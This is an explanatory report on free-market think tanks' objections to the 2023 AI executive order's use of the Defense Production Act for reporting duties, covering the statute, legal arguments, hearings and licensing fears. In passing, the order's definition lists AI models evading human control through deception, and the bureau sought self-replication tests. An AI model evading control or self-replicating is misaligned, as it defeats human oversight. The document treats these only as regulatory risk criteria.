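# Free-market think tanks on the Defense Production Act and the 2023 AI executive order

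## The law, the order and its critics

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the president direct, fund and study private industry so that the country has the goods it needs for national defense. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden made unusual use of it in one section of a long order on artificial intelligence, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The section told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government on their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. Analysts at several free-market think tanks and advocacy groups objected at once. They argued that the DPA gave the president no such authority, and that reporting would grow into licensing, under which nobody may build or release a model until the government approves it. They also expected American innovation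 to suffer. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the argument about the law continues, partly because officials in his administration have since threatened to use the DPA against an AI company.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the act in the first months of the Korean War. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, traces it to the emergency powers of the Second World War, saying the government wanted to be able to compel private firms to produce what the military needed. Baker (2021) writes in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the drafters had "steel and tanks in mind". The original statute had seven titles, but Congress let four expire in 1953, leaving Titles I, III and VII. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the expired titles included powers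 to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans.

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other customers' orders. According to Baker, the Defense Department uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, and nearly all of these uses go unnoticed outside the supply chain. Title I also includes a less often used power to allocate materials. The government used it during the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

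Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies for firms that make things the military needs and the market does not supply enough of. In September 2026, for example, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) put $11.4 million into a California manufacturer to raise its output of satellite amplifiers, according to a release that Newsroom America carried.

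Title VII holds the general provisions, including definitions, rules for voluntary agreements between companies, and the legal basis for the committee that screens foreign investment. Section 705, also in this title, lets the president demand information from companies, by subpoena if necessary. Officials usually use it to survey an industry. In November 2026 the Department of War and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced such a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defense supply chain.

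Unease about Section 705 is older than the dispute over AI. Baker notes that when President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he warned that in peacetime the provision "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. In 2021, two years before Biden's order, Baker recommended that the government consider applying the provision to AI, and observed that the Bureau of Industry and Security had not published an assessment of the American AI industry since 1994. But Baker's purpose was the conventional one of finding out where the country was short of computing power, data or talent, and then getting more.

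The biggest change to the act since 1950 has been in the meaning of "national defense". According to Mehra, the term at first covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure. Under this broader definition, Trump and Biden both invoked the act to speed up the production of coronavirus vaccines, and in 2022 Biden invoked it to relieve a shortage of baby formula. The libertarian Cato Institute now regards the whole statute as a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under both parties, as Grabow (2026) puts it in *The Defense Production Act*. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it periodically, and the current deadline is in December 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump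 could use in an AI emergency*.

### What Section 4.2 required

Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, measured the 2023 order at just under 20,000 words, 88 times the length of the median executive order, and counted 136 separate deliverables for federal agencies. Much of the order covered how agencies should buy and use AI, or asked them to write guidance. The dispute over the DPA concerns about a page of it, Section 4.2(a), in which Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days (until January 28, 2024) to impose reporting duties on private parties. The stated aim was "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

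One duty fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a dual-use foundation model. The order defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on broad data and useful across many contexts, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards on the released product did not take a model out of the definition. These companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

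- any current or planned training of such a model, including the physical and digital security around the training process
- who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all that anyone needs in order to copy the model), and how the company protected them
- the model's results in red-teaming, meaning tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, along with whatever the company had done to fix the problems

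The other duty applied to anyone, company or not, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and computing power.

A definition based on what a model could be modified to do is hard to apply before the model exists, so the order added numerical thresholds that would apply until Commerce replaced them. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations per second.

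A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. No real cluster sustains its theoretical maximum; at 40 percent of it, the same training run would take about 29 days. Biden was therefore asking for reports on clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks. The threshold for biological models was much lower. At its theoretical maximum, the same cluster would cross it in less than 17 minutes, and a cluster a hundred times smaller would need little more than a day. A laboratory could therefore have to report a biology model even if its computers were far too small to be reportable themselves.

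Section 4.2(a) required only disclosure. It did not require a license, let the government block a release, make companies wait for a reply after reporting, or set a standard that models had to meet. If a model did badly in every red-team test, its developer had to give the government the results and a description of any countermeasures, but the section did not prevent the developer from then releasing the model.

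Some of the criticism described a stronger rule than the one Biden signed. Huddleston (2024), in written testimony to Congress, stated that developers had to "submit to government run 'red teaming'". The order required developers to report the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency within the Commerce Department. Until that guidance existed, they had to report only the results of certain tests they had already conducted. A duty to report results under federal guidance arguably implies a duty to test that way, and twenty state attorneys general read it so in a February 2024 letter, which Chilson quotes. Even on their reading, the government would have set the testing method, but the section did not put officials in charge of running the tests.

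Biden cited the DPA as a whole without naming a provision. The Congressional Research Service, in *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), judged that he was "most likely" relying on the information powers in Title VII, and Chilson and Mehra both settle on Section 705. The rest of the order's Section 4.2, which would have required American cloud companies to report on foreign customers who train large models, rests on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the case against using the DPA does not apply to it.

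### The critics

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and the most prolific of the group on technology policy. His objections rest on a principle usually called permissionless innovation, which holds that people may try a new technology without asking first and that government deals with harms as they appear. On the day the order was signed, he warned in R Street's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* of "bureaucratic permission slips" and of voluntary guidance becoming a "back-door regulatory regime".

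Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy at the Cato Institute, shares Thierer's view of innovation but puts more weight on the separation of powers. She argues that even people who like the policy in the order should dislike the way Biden made it. She applied the same argument to a Republican administration in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a post that Cato promoted, she called the threat an overstep by the executive branch.

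Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. In 2024 testimony, he reviewed the DPA's purposes and concluded that Section 4.2 of the order falls outside them.

Ashley Mehra reads the statute more closely than the other critics do. Mehra was a second-year student at Yale Law School when the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, published the brief cited above. Mehra is also the most accommodating of the critics, and thinks a president could lawfully use the DPA to demand information from AI companies if the demand had a real connection to defense.

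James Czerniawski was senior policy analyst for technology at Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy organization with state chapters. Thomas Kimbrell is an investigative analyst at Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which Americans for Prosperity describes as its "sister organization". In a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn’t intelligent*, they accused Biden of inventing an emergency in order to regulate without Congress. The foundation also asked the administration for documents showing which DPA powers it was relying on and sued after more than two months without a response, as Czerniawski recounted in an article for Americans for Prosperity (2024).

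A footnote in Chilson's testimony separates his views from those of the Abundance Institute. The Mercatus Center prints a similar notice on Mehra's brief, and The Hill does the same for its contributors. It is therefore safer to attribute the arguments to the individual writers than to their institutions or publishers. The six critics also move in the same circles and borrow from one another, so their papers are not six independent findings. Czerniawski's article, for example, quotes Thierer, reproduces a post by Chilson and recommends a video by "our friends at the Abundance Institute".

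### From signing to revocation

The first reactions came on October 30, 2023, some of them before the order's text was available. Chilson's post that day assessed a press release because, he complained, the White House had put out nothing else. The sentence about red-team tests that Thierer quoted in his analysis does not appear in Section 4.2. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned against wrapping AI in "red tape". The Washington Times (2023) also reported more favorable responses. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the emphasis on testing "seems good", and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order a good step forward but wanted legislation as well.

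The DPA became the main target over the winter. On January 26, 2024, two days before the reporting duties were due, an article excerpted in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) described a joint effort by technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists to undo that part of the order. The administration answered that AI's threat to national security justified using the act. The attorneys general sent their letter a week later.

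Three of the six critics, Thierer, Huddleston and Chilson, testified for the Republican majority at a House subcommittee hearing on March 21, 2024. The hearing's title, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024), reflected the majority's opinion. Nancy Mace, the Republican chair, asked of the reporting rules, "What does this have to do with defense production?" The Democrats' witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, replied in effect that the president had turned to the DPA because Congress had passed nothing. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, made the same point with some exasperation. Chilson had mentioned 28 AI bills then before Congress, and Connolly pointed out that none had become law.

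The Bureau of Industry and Security later proposed a regulation to carry out the reporting duties, and on October 7, 2024, Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed a comment asking the bureau to withdraw it. Trump, who had promised to repeal the order, won the presidency the following month. In a January 2025 brief, Mehra advised the incoming administration to rewrite Biden's order around foreign threats. Trump instead revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

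## Did the law allow the order?

The dispute over Biden's authority is largely about Section 705, the most likely basis for the order's reporting requirements. Congress wrote that section broadly. A president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from "any person", as far as he thinks this "necessary or appropriate" to "the enforcement or the administration" of the act. The power explicitly covers industry studies "assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security quoted both passages when it set out the government's legal case in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

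Chilson objected that the order reached companies that might have no contract with the government. It did, but Section 705 allows this because it applies to "any person."

### Production and paperwork

Thierer told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head", because Biden had taken a law for encouraging production and used it to curtail some kinds of AI. Chilson wrote that the main things "produced" would be "reams of filings to the Federal Government" and a precedent for presidential regulation. The act's history partly supports them. The past uses that Mehra collects were mostly meant to get more of something, or to get it sooner: minerals for the national stockpile under Eisenhower, the Trans-Alaska pipeline under Ford, synthetic fuel research under Carter, ventilators in Trump's first term. But Section 705 lets the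 government gather information, unlike the parts of the act that direct and fund production, so any demand under it will produce filings.

Chilson acknowledged in his written testimony that officials most commonly use the section for "industrial base assessments". This was overlooked at the hearing, where Representative Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether anyone had used the act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Thierer replied, "Not that I am aware of," according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability. Chilson said he had heard of a request under Biden's order but was not aware of an earlier one. Taken literally, both answers were wrong, because the bureau has standing regulations for industrial base surveys and drafted its AI rule as an amendment to them.

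Perhaps the two witnesses meant information that officials want for regulating an industry. Chilson said something like this later in the hearing, when he told Mace that nobody had used the DPA before "for a regulatory purpose", to make a technology safer or more limited. That is a better argument, and he gave the reasoning in his written testimony. Officials normally use an industrial base assessment to decide where to spend Title III money on new capacity, but Section 4.2 would not add any AI capacity and might discourage it.

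The bureau offered an answer in its notice, more than ten months after the order. It wrote that manufacturers already put AI models into aircraft, tanks, radar and cybersecurity software, and that dual-use foundation models could make those products better. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether it had to stimulate their development. It needed safety results to judge which models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and security details to judge which ones an enemy could disable or manipulate. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons, so it wanted the results of model tests covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

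Counting the companies and their computers is an ordinary industrial base study. The arguments about reliability and security are convincing for models the military might want to buy. The link between weapons tests and production is much weaker. The bureau said the results would show whether the defense industrial base needed investment, but also that they would help ensure "adequate safeguards are in place" against theft or misuse. Section 705 lets the government ask about safeguards but not require them.

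The schedule in the proposed rule also looks more like supervision than a study. Companies would report every quarter on the past three months and their plans for the next six. A company that no longer met the criteria would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Still, Section 705 allows the president to require reports and does not limit how often, and the bureau called the exercise an "ongoing assessment".

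The list of things a president may demand sets a firmer limit. It includes information, reports, records, inspections and testimony, but not making a company run an experiment. If the state attorneys general were right that Section 4.2 forced developers to test their models by federal methods, that part of the order would have needed some other legal basis. The bureau avoided the problem by asking for the results of red-team testing that a company "has conducted".

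### No war and no shortage

Chilson also argued that the DPA is "an emergency power, but there is no emergency here". He wrote that AI was advancing quickly but building on decades of research, and that the United States was well ahead. Biden had imposed the order's duties on an "ongoing" basis, which suggested to Chilson that the supposed emergency had no end. Mace likewise complained that AI is not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset".

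The act does not require an emergency, however. Mehra quotes its aim of having critical components and technology available for defense "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report that Chilson himself cites, describes the act's powers as a way to shape industry so that it can deliver "when called upon", which means using them before the need arises. Section 705 has a loose time limit. According to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may use it while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". When the first President Bush complained about the provision in 1992, he was worried about its use in peacetime.

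Chilson has a stronger argument when he says there was no shortage. Congress was concerned about risks to "the ability of the domestic industrial base to supply materials and services", and nobody thought the country was running out of AI. Biden wrote in the order that AI capabilities were advancing at "rapid speed", and Mehra adds that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed it. This objection might have been fatal if Biden had invoked Title I or Title III. It is weaker against a demand for information, since one reason to survey an industry is to learn whether a shortage is coming. The bureau also pointed to a passage in the act that connects the international competitiveness of American industry with its ability to support defense, so the act covers more than quantity.

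### What counts as national defense

Congress defined "national defense" to include programs for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, "any directly related activity", emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact on national security", including economic security and public health or safety.

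Mehra reads these definitions by the usual rules of statutory interpretation. A term that Congress defines has only that meaning, and any words still unclear take their ordinary meaning, which Mehra looks up in legal and general dictionaries. Mehra takes "national security" to mean protecting the nation's sovereignty, safety and critical interests from threats, and accepts that most Americans would now include protecting power grids and communication networks from cyberattack.

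This much is hard to dispute, but Mehra then concludes that Congress confined national defense to "tangible areas" and that Biden was instead seeking "abstract knowledge". The word "tangible" is not in the definition of national defense as Mehra quotes it, and the definition of critical infrastructure includes the word "cyber-based". Mehra argues that presidents have historically used the act for supply problems and physical needs. That is a reasonable argument, but Mehra also says that Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defense, which makes past practice a weaker guide to its meaning.

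Mehra also doubts that AI tools or model weights are themselves critical infrastructure. This seems to me the wrong question.

The DPA's definition covers the protection of infrastructure, and a model can endanger a power grid that doesn't depend on it. The ability to automate powerful cyberattacks was one of the dangers that made a model reportable under the order. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also borrows the statute's vocabulary when it refers to a "serious risk to security, national economic security, national public health or safety".

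Mehra mostly judges the order by its vaguer aims, such as ethical development, labeling AI-generated content, and addressing bias. These come from Biden's general statements of policy at the start of the order. They are poor grounds for invoking a defense law, but Section 4.2 did not depend on them.

Mehra is most persuasive on the phrase "enforcement or administration". The information has to help the government do something the DPA provides for, such as giving orders priority, funding production or studying industrial capacity, and general usefulness to national security is not enough. On that test, the duties to report training plans, computing clusters and security measures are fairly easy to defend, and the duty to report weapons-related test results could be argued either way. The bureau's notice also lists a fourth category, absent from the order's list, that covers any "activities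 or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". A demand that broad could include information unrelated to the industrial base, and it would have been the easiest part of the rule to challenge.

### Congress and the vacuum

Huddleston's main objection applies even if the text of Section 705 authorizes the order. In her written testimony to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, she argued that Congress was already working on AI, with numerous bills and with hearings in what seemed like almost every committee. Biden therefore could not claim that lawmakers had ignored the subject, and Congress has trouble regaining such authority once a president takes it. Chilson cited a tracker showing 78 active AI bills and wrote that if Congress chooses to move deliberately, the president cannot "usurp that decision" by regulating in the meantime.

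Connolly thought this gave his colleagues too much credit. He said Congress had passed about a hundred laws in the first session of its previous term but only 31 so far in the current one, half of them to name post offices. He argued that a branch of government "creates a vacuum" when it fails to act, and he believed the president had an obligation to fill it on a subject as urgent as AI. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, agreed that Congress was too slow but replied that this "does not give the President the right to legislate for us".

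Timmons was right that, as a matter of law, inaction by Congress does not give its powers to the president. But if Section 705 covers the reports, Congress has already given its permission, and 78 unpassed bills do not withdraw it. If the section does not cover them, the vacuum Connolly described does not give the president the power to require them. The separation of powers is a good reason for courts to read a doubtful grant of power narrowly and for presidents to be careful, but the legal question still depends mostly on the statute's text.

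The order's defenders were not always careful about the statute's text either. Turner Lee told Burchett that Biden had used the DPA to give the country "some push" to act so that it would not fall behind China. Section 705 does not make that political reason a legal basis for the order.

### How a court might have seen it

Mehra draws on three cases to predict how judges would treat the order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Mehra takes from it the modest lesson that courts will not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. The case would not have settled much more than that here, because Truman claimed authority without a statute to support the seizure, whereas Biden cited one that a court would have had to interpret.

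*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) is closer. President Clinton had used a law on government purchasing to stop large federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers. That law, like Section 705, leaves much to the president's judgment. Mehra reads the appeals court's opinion as requiring a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Under that test, a general claim that the reports would reduce the misuse of AI would fail. However, the court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law, so the case supports a strict nexus test less than Mehra suggests. The bureau could also have offered its account of AI in military equipment as the nexus.

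The critics' most promising case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use an older provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. Mehra argues that the AI order might qualify, but the evidence is thin. Mehra admits to having no dollar figures for the cost, and offers as a sign of political importance the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. Those bills show political interest in AI, but they are little evidence of the size of a federal reporting duty. Chilson told the hearing that when the order came out, the common understanding was that no existing model had reached the threshold.

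Under the doctrine, courts also consider how much power the government is claiming, and the critics had a stronger argument on this point. Mace asked whether officials could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from firms in any emerging technology. Thierer said they could. Chilson answered that the order had "no limiting principle". If AI qualifies because defense manufacturers use it, many other technologies do too, although the government already surveys plenty of those without much controversy.

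Courts had developed the major questions doctrine mainly for agencies, so it was also unclear whether it applied to presidents. Mehra said only that extending it to executive orders was "not inconceivable". In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the doctrine to Trump's claim of power, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The case makes it harder to argue that presidents are exempt, but it does not settle the question because no majority applied the doctrine.

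Judges tend to defer more to presidents on foreign affairs and national security. Mehra cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries, and expects similar deference for an AI order about foreign threats. Biden's reporting duties were fairly close to such an order, since they covered the protection of model weights against theft, and the bureau named foreign adversaries among its reasons for requiring the reports.

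### The letter and the lawsuit

Opponents put their objections on record in early 2024, but neither of the two best-known efforts asked a court to strike down Section 4.2. One was a letter from twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, responding to a Commerce Department request for information. According to a release from the Utah Attorney General, they argued that the DPA lets the president order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise the development of a new technology through mandatory testing and reporting, which they called a "gatekeeping function". Their account of the act is hard to reconcile with Section 705, and Section 4.2 was a disclosure rule that did not require developers to get approval.

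The attorneys general also asked how the reporting process would work. Thierer testified in March that he had seen no answers. At the same hearing, Timmons asked whether a chief executive could go to jail for failing to comply. Turner Lee said enforcement needed more clarification, and Thierer said the attorneys general did not know either.

The other effort was a lawsuit by Americans for Prosperity Foundation for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) filed the complaint, dated January 10, in federal court in Washington. It did not challenge the order, though the headline of Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) could give that impression. In November 2023, the foundation had asked the Commerce Department for records of the legal authority for the reports and for emails of Commerce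 Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials. It had also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology about the creation of the US AI Safety Institute. The foundation's search terms included "4555", the number of Section 705 in the U.S. Code, so it had already guessed which provision the government would use.

Both agencies missed their December deadlines, according to the complaint. The foundation asked the judge to make them process the requests and release any records the law did not exempt. A win would have produced documents, perhaps including the administration's legal reasoning months before the bureau published its own, but not a ruling on whether Section 4.2 was lawful. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed after the order had ended, uses the same public-records law to seek records about the Trump administration's oversight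 of frontier AI models.

In January 2025, Mehra was still writing about what courts "may" decide if someone brought Biden's order before them. Trump revoked the order that month, so its opponents no longer had anything to challenge.

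## Would reporting lead to licensing and slow innovation?

Much of the critics' case concerned the order's consequences rather than its legality. They predicted that the reporting requirements and related federal guidance would grow into a system of prior approval. They also expected the order to lead American companies to build less AI or to build it abroad.

### How guidance could harden

Thierer wrote for the R Street Institute that agencies could sensibly use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for developers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But he worried that the order would let them "gradually convert that voluntary guidance" into regulation, and that this would be easier because Congress was doing so little. He expected the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to join in. He also thought agencies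 could use federal contracts to dictate how suppliers build their AI.

The order's text supports Thierer's prediction more than his own article does. In Section 4.3, the White House told the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure within 180 days. Officials then had 240 days to take steps "to mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof", which is the conversion from framework to mandate that Thierer predicted. If the guidelines had been finished on their deadline, the work on mandates would have been due in late December 2024, about four weeks before Trump revoked the order. However, the mandates would have applied to businesses such as power companies and banks, and the section did not require AI developers to seek approval for a model.

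Section 4.4 came closer to licensing. In it, the White House asked Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The recommendations would not be binding, but the request shows that the White House was at least considering controls on release.

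Chilson, who used to work at the FTC, gave the fullest account of how guidance can gain legal force. If a company claims to follow a federal guideline and does not, the FTC may have a deception case. In data security cases, the agency has often cited established best practices to argue that a company that suffered a breach had acted unfairly. Chilson added that courts could adopt the government's testing standards as the "standard of care," the level of caution a company must show to avoid liability for negligence.

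All of this is plausible, but it happens after a product is on the market, and a company would not need permission to launch one. Chilson also argues in the same testimony that the United States is right to handle software harms through fraud, unfair-practices and negligence law instead of a dedicated regulator. Those same laws would give the guidance its force. His remaining complaint, that a federal agency would write the standard, is reasonable but very different from a complaint about licensing.

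This route also has little to do with the Defense Production Act. Abbott (2023), in *The Biden Executive Order on AI*, criticized the order from a free-market position but did not assess Section 4, saying that the national defense provisions "may be well-grounded" and were outside Abbott's expertise. Abbott was concerned about other sections, especially a clause encouraging the FTC to use its rulemaking powers on AI. Abbott thought the FTC almost certainly had no authority to write competition rules, so the bigger risk was that it would bring misguided cases against individual companies.

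Some critics described the order in ways that made licensing look closer than it was. Huddleston called its red-teaming "government run". Mace said at the March 2024 hearing that firms would share their secrets with the Commerce Department "on a daily basis", but the order required "ongoing" reporting, and the department later proposed quarterly reports.

Mace asked about test results on politics and religion, and later guidance could have covered what models say on such contested subjects. The tests that the order named concerned dangers such as biological weapons, but its definition of red-teaming also included the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". Thierer warned the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that officials holding such results might engage in "jawboning", or informal pressure on speech. They could do that without licensing power.

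### The case against a license

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, senators suggested licensing powerful AI systems, and witnesses including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were receptive. Thierer and Chilson set out their objections to licensing in June, four months before the order, in an essay for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization.

The essay argues that a new agency makes sense only if it gathers expertise that government lacks. AI has a common technical core, but judging its use in policing or transportation takes knowledge of those fields, which existing agencies already have. An agency responsible for every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator". This is a good argument against a "Food and Drug Administration for algorithms" with power over the whole economy. It is a weaker argument against licensing the few models that might help people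 build weapons or automate cyberattacks, since one agency could plausibly gather the expertise to evaluate those risks.

Their argument about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, applies to a narrow license too. They wrote that a regulator and its industry share an interest in avoiding disruption, and that established companies that help design the rules can raise their rivals' costs. They also objected to compulsory audits. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was complete, and every formal approval would give opponents of AI another chance to block it.

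Thierer and Chilson predicted that Congress would find a new agency too contentious and that policymakers would try transparency rules first. They were roughly right about the order of events, but they had in mind rules for explaining algorithms, whereas Biden asked for safety results and training plans.

Some academic work shares their doubts about copying drug regulation. Carpenter (2024) examined whether drug-style approval would suit the most advanced models and found several poor fits. The regulated product is hard to define, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. Carpenter objects to approval "simplistically applied", though, which leaves room for a better design.

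Licensing would also be difficult to enforce. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Thierer thinks the government would need "Orwellian" surveillance to stop people from training advanced models without permission, and he doubts that China would follow the same rules. This suggests a better argument that reporting could lead to licensing than the one about voluntary guidelines. A licensing authority would first have to know who owns the big computing clusters and who is planning a large training run, and Section 4.2 would have supplied that information.

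Reporting would have removed a practical obstacle to licensing but not the legal one. Section 705 lets the president ask questions, but it does not let him block a release. Licensing would almost certainly have required a new law from Congress, and the reports might have made one more or less likely, depending on their contents.

National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that the order would still make the executive branch a "gatekeeper" against dangers that might not be real. It cited a then-unclaimed $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad as evidence that those dangers were remote. But in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level on that year's Olympiad problems. Mathematical skill does not prove that a model can help make weapons, but such rapid progress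 is a reason to want test results early.

### What the reports would have cost

The most concrete evidence on the burden of reporting is the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024. Each time a company gave quarterly notice of a large model or computing cluster, the bureau would have sent it questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete any answer the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

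The bureau expected "between zero and 15 companies" to exceed the thresholds, all of them large, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Even at $500 an hour, the whole industry would have paid $2.5 million a year. The real figure could have been several times higher, because the bureau had an interest in a low estimate and its questions were not limited to the listed topics. Mehra gave no dollar figures for comparison.

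Given these numbers, it seems unlikely that the paperwork alone would have held companies back. Chilson told the hearing that companies might limit themselves "artificially" to stay under the reporting threshold. A company would be unlikely to give up a better model to save 333 hours of work, but it might if it expected a license requirement to follow or feared for its secrets. Huddleston made the point about licensing more directly, saying investors might worry about whether the government would allow a technology "to fully develop". The prediction that reporting would slow innovation therefore depends heavily on whether it would lead to licensing.

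Chilson also said companies "absolutely could move overseas", and that some countries were recruiting them with promises of lighter regulation. Thierer mentioned a Saudi investment of about $40 billion and an open-source model from the United Arab Emirates that was 2.5 times the size of America's largest. But the proposed rule covered any entity organized under American law, "including foreign branches", so a company could not have avoided the quarterly reports by opening a laboratory abroad if it remained American.

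The risk that reported secrets could be stolen is a more serious objection. Mace quoted John Villasenor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who had warned that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list" for espionage or attacks on American computing infrastructure. She added that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. When she asked whether the department could keep the data safe, Thierer and Chilson said no and Turner Lee said yes, without elaborating.

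The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, yet still planned to receive the quarterly notices by email. It promised the confidentiality that Section 705 provides, but a legal ban on disclosure does not stop hackers. Although the order did not ask companies to hand over model weights, which a thief would want most, a file showing where the largest clusters are and how each company guards its weights would be valuable to an attacker. That risk would exist even if reporting never led to licensing.

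Critics also argued that the order would favor large companies over small and open-source developers. Thierer read the committee a line from the state attorneys general, who feared the process would "further entrench large incumbents". The immediate effect of the reporting rule would have been the opposite, because only the largest companies came near the thresholds. The most likely exception was biology, where the threshold for models was a thousand times lower. The bureau left those models to a separate survey, so its estimate of zero to 15 companies is of little use in assessing them. Its definition of a company could also include universities and research centers.

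Stout (2023), in *Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner*, expected firms with little revenue to keep quiet about their early work to avoid compliance costs, and doubted that fully open-source projects could survive. Stout's examples, TensorFlow and PyTorch, fell outside the order's definition because they are code libraries for building models, not models with tens of billions of parameters.

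Stout's argument about the weights was stronger. A developer that publishes its weights has nothing to report about how it protects them, and officials who regularly asked about protection might come to see openness as a security failure. Stout also addressed the penalties, which had puzzled the witnesses at the hearing. The act provides for fines of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for refusing production orders, and the prison term would worry executives more than the fine.

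Turner Lee replied that the order would help companies innovate by giving them "improved certainty and baselines", and that the country had fallen behind China on 5G mobile networks after taking a hands-off approach. The critics most often compared AI to the internet, which flourished under light regulation in America while Europe regulated more and produced few large technology companies. Huddleston acknowledged that many other factors were involved, and the same is true of 5G. Turner Lee's argument about certainty applies better to the order's technical guidance than to its reporting duties, which did not tell companies what a safe model was.

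### What the revocation can and cannot show

Huddleston warned that it is "typically difficult to regain control" of an issue once the executive has claimed authority over it. In a footnote to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, submitted to the same hearing, Thierer wrote that a different president could change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen". Thierer was right about the 2023 order itself, which Trump revoked after 448 days.

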